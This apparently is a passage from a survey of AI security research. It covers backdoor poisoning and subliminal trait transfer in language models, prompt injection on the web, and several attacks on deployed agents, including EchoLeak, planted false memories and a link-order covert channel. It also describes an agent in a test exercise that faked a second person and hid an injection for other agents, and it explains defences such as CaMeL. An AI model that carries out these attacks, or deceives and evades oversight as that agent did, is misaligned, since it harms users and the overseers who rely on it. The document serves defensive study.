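*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, but the team used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of model size. It trained 72 models in all, including three runs of each set-up.

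The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It took hold at every model size with 250 documents, but the team saw no success with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

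Smaller experiments gave similar results. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The team also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the attack worked.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. The fine-tuning experiment planted a more harmful behaviour, but a poisoner would find it harder to get text into a fine-tuning set than onto the public web. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

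### A harmful command that survived clean fine-tuning

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful planted behaviour, in which the model downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer.

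When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger was ordinary text that a target's own computers might well contain, so the attacker would not have to send anything. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned agents.

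Clean fine-tuning therefore can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but this backdoor took far more poisoned documents than the one that produced gibberish. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the harmful behaviour itself.

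With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so larger models evidently learned more from the same poisoned data, but the comparison can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters.

It is uncertain whether an outsider could place enough text to make up 0.1% of a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set. That would be enough if the developers' filters left the text in.

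A sandbox around the trained agent still limits the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because a harmful command has to appear among them, whatever triggered it. An invoice agent trained on poisoned data could do no more than propose a bad payment.

### Number lists that carry a preference

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an influence through training data that, unlike poisoning, can occur without anyone intending it. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

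A teacher model has a trait, such as a fondness for owls. It writes something unrelated, such as continuations of a list of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The researchers then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite animal. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls more than 60% of the time, against about 12% in the comparison.

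Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the paper describes a teacher that the researchers had made misaligned, meaning it pursued harmful aims. Students trained on its number lists produced harmful output, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. It almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This suggested that the numbers contain no message that any reader could pick up, and that the student has to start from the same weights as the teacher.

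### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Teacher and student begin with identical weights. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ_T, which slightly changes its outputs on everything, including number lists. The student then takes one small training step, Δθ_S, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If it measures the mismatch by squared error, then to a close approximation

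Δθ_S · Δθ_T = η |J Δθ_T|² ≥ 0.

The product on the left is positive when the two movements point partly in the same direction. J measures how much each copied output changes when each weight changes slightly, and η sets the size of the student's step. Since a square can't be negative, the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever data it copies.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and it outputs a number equal to twice the first weight plus the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.2. If a student with the same starting weights is then trained to match the teacher's new output, the fastest way to do so is to raise both weights, the first twice as much as the second. The student's first weight therefore moves in the same direction as the teacher's, even though its training data contains nothing about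 owls. In a model with different starting weights, the first weight might be unrelated to a preference for owls.

The theorem covers a single step, while real training takes thousands. The product can also be zero, if the copied outputs don't depend on the weights that changed.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect through a whole training run. Their teacher was a small network that recognised handwritten digits and had three meaningless extra outputs. The student was trained only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it could then recognise 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed very slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, and the student still copied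 the extra outputs as well as before. A published countermeasure that holds the student near its starting point early in training reduced accuracy only to 49%.

How much of a teacher model's fault passes to a student model depends on what the student copies. Zhang and Chen gave a teacher a fault in recognising clothes and had the student copy only the teacher's outputs for digits. Two small image networks of a common type passed on practically none of the fault, while a simpler network passed on about 40% of it.

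### A covert channel that runs inward

Subliminal learning resembles a covert channel. The teacher's preference reaches the student through small regularities in a list of numbers, much as Lampson's service could signal to its owner through system load. But here the information flows into the system that its owner wants to protect, instead of leaking out. Checking the lists for mentions of owls would miss the preference, just as checking a service's files for leaks would miss a signal sent through the load.

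The likeness is weaker on the sending side, because Lampson's service chose what to send and used a code it had agreed on with its owner. The transfer from teacher to student relies on their shared starting weights instead of an agreed code. A developer can cause it unintentionally by training a new model on an older one's output, which is a common way to make a cheaper model. The invoice company could do the same by fine-tuning its next agent on 10,000 proposals from the current one. If the current agent slightly favoured one supplier, the next might pick up that bias from proposals that never mention the supplier.

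The channel also seems to need a lot of data. Demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Gligor could give the capacity of a covert channel in bits per second, but the experiments described here measure only how often a student shows a behaviour, such as naming an owl.

### Disputes about when it happens

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments with openly available models, a preference transferred best when this addition was medium-sized, and did not transfer at all when they fine-tuned every weight.

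The model's standing instructions also mattered. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%. The method behind the strongest original results remains unclear, because Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works.

In the same month, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Adding that direction to an untrained copy produced the preference, and removing it from the teacher before it wrote its data prevented nearly all of the transfer. Different models represent the same preference with different directions, which would explain why the preference seldom passes from one model to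 another. Blank and colleagues also found that the effect needed both LoRA, or something like it, and an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's adjustment separately.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) contradicts much of this. It reported that transfer can occur without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser, and that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or design. The experiments used models that had not yet had chat training, so they leave open what usually happens with chat models. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a condition is always necessary. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the case where the starting weights are the same.

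The kind of data may matter too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions a finding that ordinary language can carry a trait between models of different designs, and a suggestion that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to do this because their data consisted of numbers.

Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since reported that better letter-counting, a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent's working environment also transferred, though the results depended on the exact set-up. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in some settings but not others, a trait can pass through the scores a judging model gives to a student's answers, so the student need not read anything the judge wrote.

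### Filters for training data

A model can pick up a trait from training text in which a filter would find little sign of it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that student models picked up a teacher model's bias from its faithful paraphrases of other text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference.

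In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 data-level defences. A teacher model with a preference for a person, country or religion wrote short answers to everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to hint at the preference. Student models from other families still picked it up from the remaining answers. In one defence, a different model reworded every answer. Another used a language model that was given the target and an explanation of the attack, but it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples.

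The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the data. After training on clean data, it almost never did.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Informed model as filter | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

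Rewording the data helped most, but it was seldom enough. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against poisoning. These findings may concern different signals. Draganov and colleagues suspect that their signal lies in wording and framing that many models associate with the target. Some of that could survive rewording, but a signal that depends on one model's exact choice of tokens probably would not.

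The attacker in these tests had a large advantage because every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead of their share. A possible explanation is that clean data does little to counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger, while thousands of ordinary answers may weaken a general preference. Neither experiment tested this.

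Another kind of filter estimates how much each example changed the model's behaviour, regardless of what the example says. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models. For one model's preference for dogs, the 30% of examples that the best method ranked highest produced the whole effect. The method did less well with elephants, and on another model its rankings of whole examples were nearly useless except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent reason for the differences. A more reliable method located the individual tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have diverged, but it requires such teachers for comparison, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim may not have suitable ones.

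*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, in which a method called STIFLE identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task. STIFLE needs sample datasets that carry hidden traits, and the paper's eight new ones all concerned favourite animals, so it may not work as well on a trait its designers did not anticipate.

Developers can also question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues asked their model directly about its favourite things, and a judging model flagged something odd in every test of the plain attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

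## Observations of deployed agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the hostile text themselves. To learn who else writes such text and what happens when deployed agents read it, they have to search the public web and study products already in use.

### Hostile text on the public web

In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang published *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, one of the first large searches for such injections. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, which correspond roughly to websites.

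A search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack to explain it. Two reviewers judged the matches, treating similar ones as a group, and kept those that served as instructions to a machine. This left 12,075 passages on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

The search found hostile text on about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter such a page roughly once every three and a half years. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can put text where a particular agent is likely to look. The count is a minimum, because the search could have missed unfamiliar wording, languages other than English, text inside pictures and sites that show hostile text only to AI visitors.

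Site operators had put 80.6% of the passages on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had published through a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. To study why people wrote such passages, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 passages from two services that scan the internet for servers. Some passages were written for more than one purpose.

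| Apparent aim | Passages |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Most of these authors seem to have wanted to keep AI systems off their pages or to spoil the data the systems collected. Someone who forbids AI developers to train on a biography is an adversary only to those developers. A few authors had more aggressive aims, and 157 of the disruptive passages contained commands, some of which would delete data if a system ran them. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the text.

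To see how many passages would work, the researchers picked 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, giving the models each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when a model received only the page's plain text, which doesn't show that the passage was hidden from human visitors. It was 1.1% for the page's code and 0.2% for the server's complete response, but about a quarter of the runs in that format failed because the pages were too long for some models.

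Small models did worst, following 8.0% of the injected passages in plain text. Closed-weight commercial models followed 0.6% across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measured changes to a summary, not how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

### EchoLeak

An agent browsing the web can often do without a particular page, but an email assistant has to read messages from anyone who knows the address. The startup Aim Security exploited this in an attack it called EchoLeak. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs.

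*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes an attack, demonstrated by Aim, that began with an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Without the user clicking on anything, Copilot read the email, found sensitive data in the user's internal files and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. It also concealed where its instructions had come from.

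Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and had repaired the flaw by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered five months very slow. He said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of vulnerability to them.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers and told Goldman that no customers had been affected. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could repair it for everyone at once, whereas server owners had to replace their own copies of Log4j. Microsoft's control of the servers also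 makes it hard for outsiders to check whether anyone used the flaw before the repair.

Researchers found a similar weakness, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could lead the assistant to search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The research service sent the request itself, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. The developers fixed the problem in early August 2025, and it too has no publicly known victims.

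### The attacks of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July. One attack was on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The security company Manifold found that another browser extension could fake the click and start a task that reads the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default the user must approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it runs immediately. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the flaw was still in the current release on 14 July, almost eight weeks after Manifold reported it.

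Another of the four was an email that plants a false memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not mention it in its reply and acted on it in a later session. They trained a model to write such emails by practising on their own agents. Each attempt on the target then used a single email, with no feedback from the target. In 56 test cases, the attack worked 87.5% of the time on the personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's tools and running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

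ChatGPT had a flaw in the feature that lets people build their own agents. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a digest from a security vendor, describes how a single phishing link could create an agent under the attacker's control. The agent inherited the victim's connections to other services, with approvals switched off, and checked the attacker's inbox every five minutes.

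In the same month, Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal things it remembered about a user. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows prompt injection, explains that Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could visit so that it could not put private data into an address it made up. Paul's web page offered Claude many links, and Claude's choices among them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson worried about, since every visit was permitted and the order of the visits conveyed the data. Anthropic closed it by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had fetched.

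According to Adversa AI's digest, all four teams in Constantin's count got in through content that an agent had read. That fits the planted memory, but the Chrome attack used a fake click from other software, so a perfect filter for web pages and emails would not have stopped it.

Cohen's account of viruses also became relevant to office documents that July. According to Willison, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot for Word alter a second document and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used the second document as a source could spread the instructions further, even without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to fix the problem before Måløy published, but Willison reported that no fix yet covered the whole class of attack.

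### A coding agent misled by its surroundings

In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic had tested human review by slipping one clearly dangerous command into the permission requests that 1,053 paid testers were reviewing. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired to test auto mode, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models, and none worked.

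On 27 August Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time on Claude Code running Opus 5. Claude downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran routine code without noticing that this would also run a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed afterwards and tried to shut the hostile program down, but auto mode blocked the command.

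Willison first called this prompt injection. A reader objected that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and on 30 August Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack".

In agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker also gives no instruction, but the model misreads a piece of text. Rehberger's attack doesn't require the model to misread anything. Ordinary programming software loaded and ran the hostile file because the archive had put it where the software could find it. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could make this mistake, because avoiding it requires predicting how every program around the model will treat each file it brings in.

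This may be why the two results for auto mode differ so much. Trajectory Labs tested 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, and a score of zero on those scenarios does not measure how well the agent understands its own file system.

The problem can also reach software outside the agent's sandbox. Adversa AI cites a July review of seven sandbox escapes in four coding tools, in which agents wrote files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, and rarely broke the sandbox directly. The invoice agent cannot run code, but suppose its developers let it save attachments in a folder from which the accounting software loads add-ons. A supplier could then take over the accounting software by sending an attachment that the agent saves there as instructed.

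### Agents with a mailbox and a wallet

Many consumer agents have broader access than the invoice agent. Personal agents such as OpenClaw work with a user's email, calendar and files. Zhang and colleagues write that these agents can also run on a schedule, checking the inbox while the user is away. In one example, an agent watches a share price, alerts the user when it crosses a set level and places a buy order if the user replies with an instruction to buy. Claude for Chrome was open to every paying Claude subscriber in July, according to The Hacker News, and one of its built-in tasks uses the food-delivery service DoorDash.

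An attack that rarely succeeds can still claim many victims when many similar agents are deployed. If a thief sent one hostile email to a million agents and 0.5% of them obeyed, the thief would have 5,000 victims. But copies of the same agent tend to react alike, so the email might instead work on almost none of them or on a large share. The thief could find out which by testing the email on their own account first.

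A seller may also be able to influence a shopping agent without stealing anything. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller's product page contained directions for any agent that read it. The seller knew nothing about the customer, but the agent knew the customer's preferences and used them to argue for the seller's product. With GPT-5 as the agent, acceptance of the product rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played all the customers, so the effect on people could be much smaller.

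The product pages did not change any facts about the products, and the customer made the final choice. A shop assistant who emphasises the most expensive suitable camera does something similar, but here the customer believes the agent is working for them. In February, Microsoft (2026) gave a hypothetical example of how costly that belief could be. A finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and the button secretly plants a recommendation in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the company signs a multimillion-dollar contract with the recommended supplier.

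### Evidence of criminal interest

Most evidence that criminals are taking up these methods comes from companies that sell security products or AI. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, and Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, described disguised injections it had observed in its internet monitoring data. Khodayari and colleagues, who cite both reports, point out that neither estimates how common such injections are on the web as a whole. They could therefore still be very rare despite the 32% rise.

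In August, the trade press article *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence that the tools were being used. Adversa AI declared that attacks on agents had stopped being "a thought experiment" in July, but it was referring to researchers' demonstrations.

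An AI agent made one well-documented attempt against real targets. From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of models that had internet access and lacked their developers' usual filters. Willison reports that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 mistook a public software project for part of its exercise. It tried to get malicious code accepted, invented a second person to vouch for the code, and hid a prompt injection in a bug report for other coding agents to read. The institute said the attempts failed and it knew of no harm. The episode suggests that hostile text may become more common even if few people decide to write it.

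### Few known victims

Successful attacks are hard to detect, so a low count of victims may be an undercount. Zhang and colleagues' attack counts as a success only if the user notices nothing, and Paul's would have looked like ordinary browsing in a log. A company that pays a forged invoice might record the payment as ordinary fraud and never check whether an agent had been influenced by something it read. Companies that do discover an attack often have little reason to publish it, as with breaches of air-gapped networks.

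Even an accurate count of victims would not show how good the defences are. Ten victims could result from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate or from 100,000 attempts with a 0.01% success rate. The passages that Khodayari and colleagues found are simple and repetitive, which suggests that few people writing such passages have tried hard so far.

There is also some evidence that defences can work. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would probably be below 0.05%. Willison was impressed but noted that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

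| Test | Who wrote the hostile text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to Irarrázaval's assistant | About 2,000 volunteers | 0 of 6,000 |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Trajectory Labs | 0 of 720 |
| Summaries of web pages, commercial models | Mostly site operators | 0.6% |
| Summaries of web pages, all 13 models | Mostly site operators | 1.6% |
| False memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A model trained for the purpose | 71.4% |
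| False memories, GPT-5.4 | A model trained for the purpose | 87.5% |

The passages from the web succeeded somewhat less often than attacks in Gray Swan's competition, which worked 3.2% of the time against agents that could act, as one would expect of text that nobody had adapted to a particular model. The rates for false memories were much higher, partly because the goal was easier. Personal agents are supposed to remember what they read in email, while Irarrázaval had told his assistant never to reveal secrets. The rates were also higher because the attacker was a model trained for the task. If thieves begin to train models in the same way, the failure rates companies see today will be a poor guide to future ones.

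## Designs that limit what a hostile input can do

Engineers can limit the harm a hostile invoice does even when they can't tell that it is hostile. Some designs for this are much older than language models, because isolated networks have always needed files from outside.

### One-way links and import gateways

A one-way link, also called a data diode, carries data in only one direction. The usual kind is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Even an attacker who completely controls the software at the receiving end cannot send anything back through the fibre.

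The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. A power station can use an outward link to publish its turbine readings, and nobody can send the station commands over it. The invoice company needs an inward link to receive invoices. Malware that arrived in a PDF could not use that link to send out the supplier register. GoldenJackal's malware carried stolen data out on the same drives that staff used to bring files in, so replacing the drives with an inward link would have blocked its route out. Stuxnet did not need a route out, and an inward link would have delivered it like any other file.

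The guarantee holds only if there is no other connection, such as a forgotten modem or a memory stick. The sender gets no acknowledgement that a file arrived, so it has to send spare copies or error-correcting data. The company also needs another way to send out its approved payments.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a pattern for importing data that also deals with content. A machine on the outer side of a one-way link converts each file into a much simpler format. The converted file crosses the link, and a separate verifier checks that it is in that format before any other program opens it. The converter has to open complicated files from strangers, so the design allows for the possibility that one of them will take it over. The verifier handles only the simple format, so its programmers can keep it small enough to check thoroughly.

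The company could convert each PDF into pictures of its pages. This would remove any scripts, and a file like the one in the FORCEDENTRY attack could at worst take over the converter. The company would lose clickable links and any digital signature, since a signature is valid only for the original file. But the pictures would still include any sentence or forged account number printed on the page.

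### Verified parsers and the seL4 kernel

A parser turns raw bytes into fields that a program can use. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, takes a precise description of a format and generates a parser with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only inputs that fit the description and never accesses memory it shouldn't. Microsoft has used such parsers for network traffic in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. Someone has to write the description correctly, which is practical for a short invoice form but hardly practical for PDF.

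The company also has to keep its programs apart, in case a hostile file compromises one of them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the C code of a small kernel called seL4 follows its specification exactly. Later proofs showed that, in a suitably configured system, a program can change only what its permissions allow (integrity) and can learn about other programs' data only through channels that the configuration permits (confidentiality).

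The seL4 team kept the kernel to about 8,700 lines of C, but the 2009 proof took around 20 person-years, so Lampson's doubts about checking larger operating systems were reasonable. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels, so it doesn't rule out the leak through system load that Lampson described. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as specified.

The company could run its PDF reader in one seL4 compartment and its payment software in another, with a single permitted channel between them. A PDF that took over the reader could not access the payment software's memory, but it could still make the reader send an amount of £1,900 through the permitted channel instead of the correct £1,000.

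### How CaMeL handles an invoice

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this kind of separation to agents. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that this separation protects the choice of actions but not the data passed to them, so CaMeL also tracks where every value came from.

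Suppose a manager asks the agent to propose a payment for this morning's invoice.

1. A privileged model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the order number and the amount, look up the order, look up the supplier's bank account in the register, and propose a payment.
2. Conventional software, which CaMeL's designers call the interpreter, runs the program.
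3. When the program needs something from the invoice's text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program calculates from the value inherits its tags. The privileged model never sees the value.
5. Before each action, the interpreter applies the company's rules to the tags on the data involved, and allows or blocks the action.

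If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier register, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send email. The program has no step that sends the register anywhere, and nothing in the invoice can add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only the paths set out in a plan made from trusted information.

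How much protection the plan gives depends on what the attacker wants. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that a plan for the task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the attack needed only actions in the plan, so the tags and rules had to stop it.

### What the supplier can still change

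Most attacks on the invoice agent would resemble those 47, because proposing a payment is exactly what the plan is for. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for transfers of money:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means at every point on every possible path, and "tainted" means that untrusted data has influenced the value. The rule therefore forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. It would block the company's proposals based on genuine invoices as well as forged ones, because the amount on an invoice always comes from the supplier. The company would have to make an exception, perhaps for amounts up to what remains on the order. Clark and Wilson wanted someone to certify such exceptions.

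The program takes the bank account from the company's own register, but it uses the order number on the invoice to choose the entry, so the account inherits the invoice's tags. The company might still allow the account to be used because the register lists only real suppliers. A hostile invoice could then cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to anyone outside the register.

Untrusted data can also determine which planned branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity. For example, if the plan sends invoices above £5,000 to a senior clerk, a thief can avoid the senior clerk by asking for £4,990.

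The plan may even let the attacker choose which actions the system takes. One banking task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's privileged model had written a program with a branch for each tool, so that the file's contents could select any of them. This recreated Cohen's general interpretation inside the plan, and attacks succeeded this way when CaMeL's rules were switched off.

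A hostile invoice can also still mislead the clerk. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the message but not the recipient. Similarly, if the quarantined model writes the short reason on each proposal, a hostile invoice could lead it to write that the supplier had confirmed the details by phone. The company can prevent this by having conventional software insert the order number and the amount into a fixed sentence. The clerk would then read nothing the supplier wrote, although the amount could still be false.

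Garby and colleagues built their own agent, and the only attack that succeeded against it was of this last kind. The user asked the agent to pay whatever was listed as due in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and placed it outside what CaMeL was meant to prevent. Tags can show that a figure came from the file, but not that the file's contents are false.

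### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these researchers use, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. CaMeL's designers reported that their agent completed 77% of them, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Others have since run CaMeL and measured much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

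| Who ran the test | Tasks | Compared with | Completed in the comparison | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers | AgentDojo | No defence | 84% | 77% |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo, banking only | CaMeL with its rules off | 66.7% | 37.5% |

The last two rows compare CaMeL with something other than an undefended agent, so they don't measure everything an agent loses by using it. SecureClaw also had to adapt CaMeL's published code to its set-up, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. The banking figures come from 16 tasks, each run three times, and have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. A broader comparison, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), still supports the general picture. It tested ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also lost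 the most completed tasks on four of the five models.

Some of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it needs to know in advance what form each tool's results will take. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, with no rules in force. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

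The rules then block some tasks outright. This is clearest in the banking rerun, where turning on the rules cut successful runs from 32 to 18 out of 48. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read in an untrusted file, which is also the invoice agent's entire job.

### FIDES and the labels on a conversation

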